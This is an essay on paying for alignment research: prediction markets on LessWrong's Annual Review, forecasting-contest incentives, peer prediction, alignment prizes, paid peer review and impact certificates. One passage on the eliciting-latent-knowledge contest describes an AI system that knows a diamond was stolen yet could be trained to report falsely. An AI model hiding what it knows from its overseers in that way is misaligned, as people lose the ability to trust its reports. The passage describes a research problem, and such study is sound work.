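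## Rewarding predictions of later judgement

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out only if a particular event happens. Suppose a share pays 100 points if a post wins a place in the Annual Review, and it trades at 30. Traders are then giving the post about a 30% chance. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

A forum could use that price to rank new posts or pay authors part of a prize long before the verdict. If winners get $400, the author of a post trading at 30% could take $120 now instead of waiting up to two years for a verdict that may go against them.

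### LessWrong's markets

In February 2024, the LessWrong team launched prediction markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with a play currency called mana. When a post reaches 100 karma, a bot opens a market on whether it will make the top fifty in its year's review. Every market starts at 14%. According to *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024), the site would show a post's karma in gold if traders gave it more than a 50% chance. The team hoped that the review judged lasting value better than karma does, so that good forecasts of its results would improve authors' incentives straight away.

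One trader noticed that the bot's starting price was easy to beat. At 14%, a small bet against a post costs about 86 mana and pays 100 if the post misses the top fifty. The bot offered that price even on fundraising appeals, April Fools' jokes and a link to an obituary, which people were unlikely to vote for as the year's best writing. Often nobody had traded yet, so the first person to look could take the profit.

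The trader typically made only about 10 mana for every 100 risked, and so had to be right more than ten times for each mistake to come out ahead. Even when Manifold let people exchange mana for dollars, a correct bet on a new post earned roughly ten cents. The trader did it partly to practise forecasting and partly because the wrong prices were annoying. A LessWrong developer welcomed the plan to publicise the strategy, presumably because more traders would make the prices more accurate.

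None of this shows that 14% was too high on average. The trader found 364 posts from 2024 with at least 100 karma, and fifty winners out of 364 is 13.7%. Someone who bet against every post at 14% would have roughly broken even.

The true rate could be somewhat lower, since posts with less than 100 karma can win too. The trader's search also found only 4,244 posts from 2024, while *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* counts 4,826. If the search missed the same proportion of high-karma posts, there were about 414 high-karma posts in total, and the rate was at most 12%. However, 18% of the markets in a sample from all resolved years ended in a win. That sample left out markets with fewer than three traders, and people probably trade more on posts that have a real chance of winning.

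So the starting price was about right for the average post but far off for many posts. LessWrong could easily fix part of this by having the bot set a starting price of 2% for announcements and jokes.

### How accurate the prices have been

The sample comes from *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, in which a LessWrong user collected prices from Manifold's resolved markets, including 366 on the Annual Review. The user measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower is better. Because it's easy to get a low Brier score when nearly everything loses, the user converted it to a skill score:

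skill = 1 − Brier score / [base rate × (1 − base rate)]

A perfect forecaster gets 1. Someone who gives every post the group's average chance, here 18%, gets 0.

| When the user recorded the price | Skill score | Implied Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Three days after the market opened | 0.12 | 0.130 |
| Halfway through | 0.21 | 0.116 |
| Three days before the result | 0.44 | 0.083 |

The halfway price is the most relevant one for a forum, because most markets reach their halfway point months before the review opens. If prices were well calibrated, with posts trading at 30% winning 30% of the time, the skill score would equal the square of the correlation between price and outcome. A score of 0.21 would then mean a correlation of about 0.46. That's respectable, since all these posts had already reached 100 karma. But traders could see each post's exact karma, and some of their accuracy may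 have come from that.

By three days before the result, traders can also see which posts have nominations and what reviewers wrote. Even so, only ten of the 100 Manifold topics in the user's table had a lower skill score at that stage, so LessWrong's voters seem fairly hard to predict.

These figures are provisional. A commenter pointed out that nobody can know when a market opens whether it will end up with three traders, so the filter used information from the future. The user agreed and said they would withdraw the post while looking for a fix. The skill score also mixes calibration with the ability to tell winners from losers, and the user didn't publish a separate calibration curve for the review markets.

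Few people trade in these markets. Of the 40 LessWrong markets on Accrue's *Manifold Creator* page, which appears to list the busiest ones first, 26 had fewer than ten traders, and the most popular had 39. Manifold reported that its calibration stops improving once a market has between 10 and 20 traders. One person can easily move the price in a market with few traders. The page for Manifold's *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty* showed a price of 24%, apparently because a single trader had bet 10 mana.

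Other traders have little reason to correct such prices early. *Manifold Markets* (2024) describes a market on head transplants where a nearly certain bet might return less than 1% a year. Someone who bets against a LessWrong post at 4% puts up 96 mana to win 4, and may wait almost two years for the payout. The trader who profited from the 14% prices advised people to wait until late November, just before the review. Waiting makes sense for traders, but by then the author has long since decided what to work on next. A forum that wanted useful early prices would have to pay extra for early trades.

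### A contest that karma predicted better

In 2022, Open Philanthropy ran the Cause Exploration Prizes, a contest for essays about problems it might fund. Many entrants posted their essays on the EA Forum, and Manifold opened a market on whether each entry would win first or second place.

Four entries won. The markets' favourite, on pesticides and other substances that harm the nervous system, took first place, and another winner ranked fourth in the markets. But no trader had bet in favour of the other two winners, which were about sickle cell disease and shareholder activism. The ten entries with the most karma also included two of the four winners.

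Karma did better when a commenter also counted honourable mentions. Nine of karma's top ten had won something, compared with seven of the markets' top ten. The commenter suspected that traders had got much of their information from karma.

This comparison is a little unfair to the markets, because traders were forecasting only first and second place. An essay very likely to get an honourable mention but very unlikely to win should have had a low price. A gap of two entries in ten could also easily be luck.

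An entrant wondered whether the judges had taken forum votes into account, which would have given karma an advantage. Open Philanthropy replied that blind, independent review had dominated the decision, which makes influence from votes less likely but doesn't rule it out. Judges and forum readers may also have liked the same essays. In any case, a market is worth running only if it predicts better than karma, and there was no sign that this one did.

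### What traders have reason to notice

Voters in the Annual Review judge whether a post was an important intellectual contribution, and the highest vote is reserved for what *The LessWrong 2022 Review* calls "a crucial piece of intellectual progress". But traders earn mana by predicting how LessWrong users will vote, and have no reason to care whether those users are right.

The trader who bet against the bot said that some of the bets came from a feeling for the whims of the review. One safe bet was against a list of 45 project ideas in interpretability research, which the trader thought was a good post for the right reader but obviously wouldn't make the top fifty. If LessWrong paid authors according to the market's prices, a list like this would earn its author almost nothing, even if it got several people started on useful research.

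Traders also put effort where they can profit rather than where readers need help. A trader can easily earn a few cents by betting that an obituary won't win, while working out whether a difficult alignment result will hold up could take days and earn the same amount.

Showing the forecasts may also influence the vote, because gold karma suggests to voters which posts deserve a nomination. If people vote for the gold posts partly because they're gold, the forecasts will look more accurate than they should. LessWrong could measure this by hiding the gold on a random half of the qualifying posts and comparing how the two halves do in the vote.

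Authors can trade on their own posts too. An author may know that several friends plan to nominate a post, or that a follow-up experiment has failed. Trading on such information makes the price more accurate, so it does little harm while only mana is at stake. Trading by authors is more harmful if the forum rewards them according to the price. If a forum paid authors $10 for each percentage point, the 10-mana bet that apparently moved a market from 14% to 24% would earn the post's author $100.

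Voters can affect the outcome they are betting on. A single high-karma user's strongest vote could decide whether a post near the cut-off gets in. Someone who has bet against a post also gains by writing a harsh review of it.

That last incentive could be useful, since the Annual Review has too few critics. A researcher who finds a serious mistake in a popular post could bet against it, publish the criticism, and profit if it convinces voters. At ten cents a post, nobody would do this for the money. With larger stakes, the forum would get more criticism, both honest and dishonest, and voters would have to tell them apart.

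*Using Prediction Markets to Generate LessWrong Posts*, evidently a joke, describes an author who uses markets to choose every character of a post. For each character, the author opens 256 markets, one per option, on whether moderators will feature the post if that character comes next, then types the one with the highest price. A 5,000-character post would need about 1.3 million markets. But an author could realistically test five topics this way and choose the one with the highest price, even if it mattered little.

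### Contests that reward bad forecasts

A forum could instead score people on their forecasts and reward the most accurate, as several forecasting sites do. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that such scores can discourage useful or honest forecasts.

If the site ranks people by their average Brier score, they do best by choosing easy questions. Someone who forecasts a 20% chance when the true probability is 20% can expect a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. So a forecaster whose average is already 0.16 should skip every question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know the probability exactly. On a research forum, those questions are about the posts for which readers most need a forecast.

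Adding up points across questions removes that problem but encourages people to copy the crowd's forecast on every question. One of the two researchers, a top-50 forecaster on the site Metaculus, thought that someone who only copied the crowd could reach its top 100 within a few months. Competition also makes forecasters secretive. A top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they now commented less, especially in tournaments with prize money, because sharing information helped their rivals.

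Prizes for the top few places reward exaggerated forecasts. In one simulation, a forecaster who knew the true odds on all five questions competed against 30 others. Honest forecasts put this person in the top three 13.5% of the time, and distorting two of them raised that to 17.3%. With more questions, luck matters less and distorting forecasts helps less.

The largest distortion came from a scoring rule that several sites used. It averages a forecaster's errors over the time a question stays open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in exactly two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". If the event happens, the forecast for those two weeks determines the whole score. If it doesn't, the same forecast counts for only 2 weeks out of 52. The best forecast to enter for the first two weeks is therefore

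0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 74%

although the forecaster believes 10%. A forum could make this mistake with a question such as "Will anyone find a serious error in this post within a year?", which can end early only if the answer is yes. Sempere and Lawsen's remedy is to divide by the time the question was due to stay open, so that the first two weeks count equally in both cases.

They also suggested replacing prizes for the top places with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. Another proposal was to pay forecasters as a group for their combined accuracy, so that they gain by sharing what they know. This seems especially suitable for a research forum, where an explanation of why a post will hold up is often more useful than the probability that it will.

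A forum that can carefully judge only a few posts can still use forecasts. Suppose it gets 200 technical posts a month and has a panel that can judge ten. It could take bets on the panel's verdict for all 200, draw ten at random once betting has closed, and return the stakes on the rest. Traders would have to take every post seriously because any of them might be drawn. The prices couldn't influence the panel's verdicts if the panel never saw them. The winnings on those ten posts would need to be large, though, because traders would earn nothing from 95% of their research.

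### When no verdict ever comes

Some alignment research may have no trustworthy verdict to bet on, even years later. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, is a way to pay reviewers for honest ratings without such a verdict. It pays each reviewer according to how well their rating predicts another reviewer's rating.

Suppose a post is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Ines and Jonas each read it separately, and each reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time. They agree if both are right (a 64% chance) or both are wrong (a 4% chance). So when Ines thinks the post is sound, there's a 68% chance that Jonas does too.

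The software knows these numbers. If Ines reports "sound", it forecasts a 68% chance that Jonas will say "sound" and a 32% chance that he'll say "flawed". It then gives Ines the natural logarithm of the probability it had assigned to Jonas's actual report. That's −0.39 if they agree and −1.14 if they don't. If Jonas is honest, an honest Ines can expect

0.68 × ln(0.68) + 0.32 × ln(0.32) ≈ −0.63

and if she reports the opposite of what she thinks, she can expect

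0.32 × ln(0.68) + 0.68 × ln(0.32) ≈ −0.90

The forum can turn these scores into positive payments, for example $20 plus $10 times the score:

| What Ines does, if Jonas is honest | Chance that they agree | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the post and reports honestly | 68% | $13.73 |
| Reads it and reports the opposite | 32% | $11.02 |
| Doesn't read it and says "sound" | 50% | $12.37 |

Ines earns the most by answering honestly, even though nobody ever finds out whether the post was sound. But reading the post earns her only $1.36 more than guessing. Reading raises the chance of agreement by only 18 percentage points, so the forum would have to pay about $280 more for agreement than for disagreement to make an hour of reading worth $50 to her. A careful reviewer would then earn $280 less about a third of the time through bad luck.

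### Agreeing without reading

Ines and Jonas can do even better by both saying "sound" every time. They then always agree and earn $16.14 each without opening the post. Once Jonas does this, Ines loses money whenever she reports a flaw, so neither has a reason to go back to honest reviewing. They don't need to plan this, because if reviewers on a friendly forum usually praise posts, each new reviewer will learn that praise earns money.

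Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a fix in 2013. Two reviewers each rate several posts, with some overlap. The software scores them by how often they agree on the same post, minus how often their ratings of different posts agree. If both always say "sound", both rates are 100% and they score zero. Honest reviewers agree 68% of the time on the same post and 50% of the time on different ones, so they score 0.18.

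This stops people from giving every post the same rating, but reviewers can still agree on something easier to see than quality. Suppose half the posts are by well-known authors, and both reviewers call those sound and the rest flawed. They agree on every shared post and on half of the unrelated pairs, so they score 0.50. That's nearly three times what honest reviewers earn, and rating this way takes a few seconds per post. Reviewers could do just as well by going on length, tone or karma.

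The original scheme also requires the forum to know how often posts are sound and how accurate reviewers are. Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", published in 2004, avoids this requirement by asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If readers expect 5% of the group to call a post flawed and 15% do, those 15% earn a bonus despite being a minority. But this method works best with many respondents, and a technical alignment post may have only six qualified readers.

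In ordinary peer prediction, an expert who sees something others miss has a reason not to report it. Suppose Ines finds a subtle flaw and knows that only one reviewer in five would notice it. Under the original payments, she can expect to earn about $10.12 for reporting the flaw and $14.63 for calling the post sound.

Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown argued in 2016 that peer prediction is a poor way to get careful reviews, because reviewers can agree on signals that take little effort to observe. They preferred to check a random sample of ratings against a trusted evaluator's and pay a flat rate for the others. A forum could do this by including in each reviewer's list a few posts that experts have already studied closely, without saying which. Ines would then have a reason to report the subtle flaw, provided the experts had found it too.

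## Prizes, bounties and payment after results

A forum that has a few evaluators it trusts can let them, rather than voters, decide who gets paid. It may not need many evaluators. Suppose an expert's errors are typically a third the size of an ordinary voter's, and voters' errors have a correlation of 0.1. One expert is then about as accurate as 100 voters combined, and two experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are more accurate than any number of voters.

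But a small panel of experts might manage to read only a few dozen entries, while LessWrong's voters get through thousands of posts a year. Authors also know who the judges are, so they can read what a particular judge has published and write something similar. It's harder to write for the average taste of a thousand strangers.

### The AI Alignment Prize

The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds between November 2017 and December 2018. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, who both wrote on LessWrong, organised it, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano paid for it. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) set very loose rules. Entrants had to publish novel ideas about aligning AI smarter than humans, at any length. The judging was openly subjective, and Christiano had the final say.

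| Round ended | Entries | Minimum prize pool announced | Amount paid | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Over 40 | $5,000 | $15,000 | 6 |
| Spring 2018 | 37 | $10,000 | $15,000 | 5 |
| June 2018 | 12 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 2 |
| December 2018 | 10 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 4 |

That makes $60,000 in all. (LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives a total of $50,000, but its own figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000.)

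The prize led to some work that might not exist otherwise. Garrabrant won the first round with the post that divided Goodhart's law into four kinds. In the discussion of the results, which Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) published in *Announcement*, he said the post had been about 20% written for months and that he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. Finishing it also got him writing publicly. Vanessa Kosoy, who won $7,500 in the third round for an essay on her research agenda, said she would probably have skipped or delayed the essay without the prize, because she was reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems.

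When Garrabrant entered the second round, he had four posts to choose from, and he noticed that the ones he thought most insightful had the least karma. His shortlisting method guaranteed this, because he had kept only posts that no other post beat on both karma and insight. The pattern is therefore not evidence against karma. He left the choice to the judges, who accepted all four as his entry.

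The judges gave the top prize in the second round to a paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. After Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) announced this, a commenter asked why a prize meant to stimulate new work should go to a 67-page paper that was already under way. Christiano, who apparently wrote the main reply, wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money, and he worried that paying only for additional work would push every winner to make it look as though the prize had made a difference. It is much easier for judges to assess a paper than to assess what its author would have done without the prize.

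The drawback of this policy is that most of the money goes to people who already have support. A commenter could not find any winner whose main project was outside alignment. Alexander Turner, who won $2,500 in the third round, replied that he had developed his idea in his spare time while researching molecule design, spending perhaps five to ten hours a week on it over a few months. He was one of only two winners among 12 entrants, and if he worked on the idea for three months, he earned roughly $20 to $40 an hour.

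Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) responded to the drop in entries by giving people until the end of the year to enter the fourth round. The number of entrants per month still fell, from nearly five in the third round to fewer than two in the fourth, although the announced pool per entrant had risen from about $125 in the first round to $1,000 in the last. One entrant thought that about 30 newcomers had tried early on and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could hope to write.

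In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize after that round. Slepnev wrote in the comments that he had suggested stopping because he didn't enjoy running a project that wasn't growing. He thought nobody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000, and that ten times as much money would mostly attract bad entries. He thought the prize needed more prestige, but he didn't know how to create it. The EA Forum's regular prize for its best posts, which began in 2018, has also ended.

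Some commenters thought the organisers had given up too soon. If a few people produce most of the best research, established researchers will win the first rounds of almost any prize. Newcomers may need to see the prizes continue before they spend six months preparing to compete. One commenter therefore wanted organisers to promise at the start to keep awarding prizes for a substantial time, while admitting that this would be expensive.

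Another commenter suggested splitting the prize in two. One would be a conventional award that made the field more prestigious. The other would run continuously and pay authors the value of any work as soon as it met a certain standard, minus any salary or grants they had already received for it. If the judges valued a result at $10,000, an author with an $8,000 grant would get $2,000 and an unfunded author would get the full amount.

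Under the continuous prize, a student would only have to reach the standard, not beat Garrabrant. Authors could also publish as soon as they were ready, whereas a contest with a deadline gives them a reason to hold ideas back so that rivals can't build on them. But subtracting grants from the prize makes a grant worth less to anyone who expects to win, and the judges would have to keep their standard steady as the money ran low.

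The comments persuaded Slepnev that a competition was the wrong tool for beginners, who need gradual rewards. He came to favour something more like a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring.

### Paying for an answer to one question

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, offered prizes for ideas on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief steals it and tampers with the camera so that the picture looks normal. The system's internal calculations may still contain the information that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to train the system to report this when asked, even though its trainers can see only the picture.

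The Alignment Research Center tested each proposal in its ELK contest by looking for a counterexample, a situation in which the training would still produce a system that gave false answers. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that staff first evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. According to LessWrong, the contest eventually drew 197 entries and paid $274,000 to 32 winners.

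The Center's contest received about twice as many entries as the AI Alignment Prize did in four rounds. The money probably helped, since the Center paid about $1,400 per entry and the earlier prize about $600. The narrower question may also have helped, because newcomers could work out what would count as progress and entrants whose proposals failed could learn exactly why. The two contests differ in too many ways to tell how much each factor mattered.

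A sponsor can also set a narrower question. ALTER, a nonprofit where Kosoy works, offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the research agenda she had described in her prize-winning essay, with entries due before October 2023. It listed suitable topics, such as how a system should learn when some of its mistakes can't be undone, and said it might offer the winners a job.

This is close to a bounty, a payment to anyone who completes a specified task. Bounties suit work that a sponsor can describe before anyone has done it, such as proving a conjecture, repeating an experiment or finding an error in a paper. The judges then mostly have to check whether the answer is right, because the sponsor has already decided that it's interesting. But nobody could have offered a bounty for Garrabrant's taxonomy, because recognising that the four kinds needed separating was most of the work.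 And if the sponsor describes the task badly, people will collect the money for work that fits the description but isn't what the sponsor wanted.

Some contests deliberately reward work that could change the judges' minds. Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest offered prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 for essays that might change the funder's own views on AI risk. Schukraft (2023) reported the winners from 135 submissions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. This approach makes sense for a grantmaker whose views direct a lot of money, but it would make less sense as a general way to reward research, since a result can be valuable without changing any particular funder's mind.

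Large contests also use a lot of expert time. One alignment essay contest had about ten students grade every entry without seeing the authors' names, and about five senior researchers judged only the entries that scored 85 or more. This saves the senior researchers' time but gives students the power to reject unusual ideas. A commenter on a set of alignment contests worried that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would look fishy to established machine-learning researchers.

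Prizes and bounties move the risk of failure from the funder to the author. Suppose a project takes $10,000 worth of time and has a 20% chance of success. A grantmaker who funds five such projects spends $50,000 and has a 67% chance of at least one success. If five people compete for a bounty instead, each has about a 13% chance of collecting it, so the bounty has to be about $74,000 to cover their costs. The sponsor pays out 67% of the time, so it still spends $50,000 on average.

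So the bounty costs the sponsor as much as the grants did, and the researchers now bear the risk. Most would want extra money for that, and those without savings can't take part. A bounty is a better deal for the sponsor only if it attracts people the sponsor wouldn't have known to fund, or people who would do the work for less.

### A journal that pays its reviewers

Judges can also pay the people who evaluate research. The organisers of ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment research, took more than eight months to publish their first nine workshop papers. They had assigned reviews to the submitting authors at random, and according to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), people often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the next issue, the organisers offered about $200 for a useful review, about $400 for an excellent one and $100 more for a public summary.

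This came to about $850 per paper, according to the Alignment Journal, which grew out of the project. Reviewers submitted their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors' replies. The organisers couldn't tell how much of the early promptness came from the money and how much from the conference deadline.

The journal's managing editors, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, argued that peer review is scarce because individual reviewers gain so little from it. Their tentative pay scale is

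payment = ($100 + $20 × pages) × quality + $100 × weeks early + bonus

where quality is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for a standard one, weeks early counts from a four-week deadline, and the bonus is $300 for writing the public summary. A standard review of a 20-page paper that arrives a week early earns $600. An excellent one that arrives two weeks early, with the summary, earns $1,500. The editors considered an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable, because they estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

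Reviewers in this scheme earn more by impressing the editor, who may have favourites. Unlike peer prediction, the scheme doesn't reward them for agreeing with one another. The editors acknowledged the risk of favouritism and expected some reviewers to suspect that praise paid better than criticism. Some government employees can't accept the money, so the journal plans to let reviewers direct it to a charity.

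A medical journal tested a simpler scheme, a flat fee for reviewers. Of the people offered cash, 50% completed a review, compared with 42% of those who weren't. The typical paid review arrived in 11 days instead of 12, and editors rated the two groups' reviews about equally good. If alignment researchers respond similarly, a flat fee will bring in more reviews but not better ones. The Alignment Journal pays extra for good reviews, which might improve their quality.

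The public summary, which the Alignment Journal calls a reviewer abstract, may matter more than the payments. In it, one reviewer of each accepted paper explains the paper's strengths and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work and who should read it. Readers learn much more from this than from a score or a decision to publish. The journal also plans to give reviewers an AI-written report, but only after they have submitted their own, so that it doesn't sway their first opinion.

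To get into the Alignment Journal, a paper must be correct, offer some insight into how intelligent systems work, and be "the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers." The last criterion is almost the opposite of karma's bias towards broad appeal, since a paper that only thirty people can use may still qualify.

The criteria also show how much the choice of judges matters. The eight senior editors want claims that would still be important if any particular model or dataset disappeared. They expect to reject most papers that introduce benchmarks or test models for dangerous abilities, unless these also make a theoretical advance. This focus on theory fills a gap, because machine-learning conferences already publish a lot of experimental work. But a researcher who wants to publish in the journal now has a reason to add theory to a project that may not need it.

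In 2026 the journal was inviting selected authors to submit, and it planned to open to everyone in October. It will be some time before anyone can compare its selections with karma rankings. In April 2026 The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of economics and policy research, was also considering whether to evaluate more technical AI safety research without duplicating the Alignment Journal's work (*Team Discussion*, 2026).

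### From author to investor to final buyer

Retroactive funding, such as a prize for finished work, pays for work after its results are known. Its main drawback is that authors need money while they're working. Certificates of impact are one way to provide that money. *Impact Markets*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares them to venture capital for charity.

Suppose an alignment researcher needs $20,000 for a project. There is a 25% chance that it will produce a result worth $120,000 to a later funder, and otherwise it will produce nothing. The process would go like this:

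1. The researcher writes a certificate that describes the project and entitles its owners to the credit for it. On average it will be worth 25% of $120,000, or $30,000.
2. An investor buys 80% of the certificate for $20,000, and the researcher keeps the rest.
3. The researcher does the work.
4. A final buyer, usually a charitable funder, examines the result. If it's good, the buyer pays $120,000 for the certificate, of which the investor gets $96,000 and the researcher $24,000. If the project failed, the buyer pays nothing and the investor loses $20,000.

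The investor gets back $24,000 on average, a 20% profit. The researcher gets the money up front and a share of any success, and the final buyer never pays for a failure.

The final buyer does pay indirectly for other people's failures. A grantmaker who could pick projects as well as the investor would make four $20,000 grants on average for each success, spending $80,000. The final buyer spends $120,000. The higher price is worth paying only if fewer than one in six of the grantmaker's own choices would succeed. That could be the case if, for example, the investor has worked with the researcher for years and the grantmaker has only a ten-page application.

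Certificates don't make alignment research easier to judge. Like traders betting on the Annual Review, investors will back whatever they expect the final judge to like.

### A small trial

Alexander and Manifund, a charitable funding site, tried certificates in 2023 with eighteen small projects. Investors bought shares in the projects, and Alexander and a few others later decided what the results were worth. Based on figures Austin Chen of Manifund gave afterwards, investors put in about $34,000, and the judges valued the results at between $21,000 and $31,000.

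About $8,000 of the investment went to one project, which subsidised betting on Polymarket, a prediction site that uses real money. A relative of the project's founder had supplied 93% of that sum, so Chen thought it was weak evidence of how well outside investors choose. Investors put about $26,000 into the other projects and may have roughly broken even on them. Both men thought the round had gone fine but had not been a resounding success. Afterwards, Chen was more inclined to think that one organisation choosing early projects very carefully might do better than a market. He also suspected that restricting investment to people who met legal wealth or income requirements had kept out some good judges.

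Founders struggled to price their projects. One sold his whole project for less than it turned out to be worth, and another asked for so much that nobody invested. Investors can also lose money on a good idea if the researcher doesn't do the work. One researcher who had received $540 admitted that none of the promised code, data or papers had appeared yet, because other projects kept taking priority.

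The judges' tastes also mattered a lot. One commenter thought the Polymarket investment could have been avoided if the judges had written a paragraph about each project beforehand. Alexander replied that his previous grant round had received about 500 applications, and commenting on all of them would take longer than choosing the grants himself. He hoped a larger market would have many final buyers with different tastes. Another commenter suggested that investors pay for the judges' first impressions, so that the judges would write them only where they were useful.

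The trial also ended too early to measure most of the results. The judges had decided to value unfinished projects partly on their prospects, and one judge valued a project at $50,000 because they saw a 5 to 10% chance that it would be worth more than $1 million. Commenters objected that this turned the final judgement into another forecast and could reward hype. They also distrusted the judges' enthusiasm for a class that had taught about sixty people ideas popular in their own community. Alexander answered that sixty people for a year was impressive, because he had expected a few to turn up once and drift away, but that nobody could yet tell what the students would go on to do.

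This problem would be worse for an alignment forum. Investors will want a much larger profit if the final buyer waits five years for better evidence, but if the buyer pays after one year, the price will depend on roughly the same impressions that produce karma.

### When harm costs nothing

The main objection to certificates is that a project can do harm, but its certificate can't be worth less than zero. Suppose a project is equally likely to do $100,000 of good or $300,000 of harm. Its average value is

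0.5 × $100,000 − 0.5 × $300,000 = −$100,000

so nobody should start it. But the final buyer will pay $100,000 if it goes well and nothing if it goes badly, so the certificate's average value is

0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $50,000

If the project needs $30,000, an investor can expect a $20,000 profit from funding it. The investor would even prefer it to a safe project that needs the same amount and is certain to do $40,000 of good.

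Ordinary prizes have the same flaw, since nobody fines the losers. Certificates make it more serious because they bring in outside money before the work starts. Projects that depend on that money may also be worse than average, because some will have been turned down by every careful grantmaker.

AI research seems especially exposed to this problem. A researcher might publish a technique that makes models easier to understand, and companies might use it mainly to build more powerful ones. A commenter on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* was very interested in certificates but expected current designs to make the alignment problem worse. Progress in AI comes largely from shared knowledge and software, the kind of thing these markets fund well. The markets also don't account for harm that appears much later.

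Some people replied that startups pose the same danger, because their investors also can't lose more than they put in. That's true, although courts and regulators can sometimes make a company pay for the damage it does. Critics answered that mistakes in AI might be irreversible, and that nobody can yet say reliably whether founding some of the leading AI companies did more good than harm. A commenter who accepted that the harm could be large still wanted it compared with the benefits, which nobody has measured.

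The most popular remedy is for final buyers to ask whether a project was a good idea when it began, and to pay nothing if it wasn't, however well it turned out. In the example, the buyer would refuse to pay because the project had an average value of −$100,000. If investors expected this, they wouldn't fund the project.

However, the buyer then has to work out what people could have known at the start, after seeing that everything went well. That's difficult, and it brings back much of the work that paying for results was supposed to avoid. Having more buyers makes investors less dependent on one person's taste, but it also makes this problem worse, because a single careless buyer can make a harmful project profitable. If each buyer has a 3% chance of wrongly approving the project, the chance that at least one will is 14% with five buyers and 46% with twenty. With twenty buyers, the certificate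 is worth about $23,000.

A stricter version of the rule, which never paid more for a project than its expected value at the start, would also stop good projects. The alignment project above had an expected value of $30,000 and a 25% chance of success. If the buyer paid at most $30,000 for a success and nothing for a failure, the certificate would be worth only $7,500 on average, and nobody would put in the $20,000 that the researcher needs. It's better to use the starting value only to decide whether a project qualifies, then pay for the full result.

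Another proposal is compulsory insurance. Payor suggested that insurers sell a kind of option that pays out if a certificate's value turns negative, and that they put up collateral to cover it. The insurer in the example would have a 50% chance of paying $300,000, so it would have to charge at least $150,000. Subtracting that from the certificate's $50,000 leaves −$100,000, the project's true average value, so no investor would buy.

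Insurance works well in principle, but somebody still has to put a price on the harm, and no insurer has enough collateral to cover a catastrophe. A theoretical paper would also be hard to insure, because its harm, if any, might appear ten years later in another company's product.

Short selling a bad project's certificates doesn't help much either. Short sellers profit if the price falls, but $50,000 is the correct price for a certificate with a 50% chance of paying $100,000. The price is wrong only as a measure of how much good the project does, and short sellers can't profit from that error.

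Impact Markets was running a certificate contest on the EA Forum when critics raised these objections. It let the contest continue but decided not to start another the following month. It also promised to consult Christiano, Alexander and others, and to warn other groups building similar markets. A forum that still wanted to use certificates could limit them to work with little potential for harm, such as checking published results or explaining existing ones. Much of that work is easy to specify in advance, so an ordinary bounty would often work just as well.
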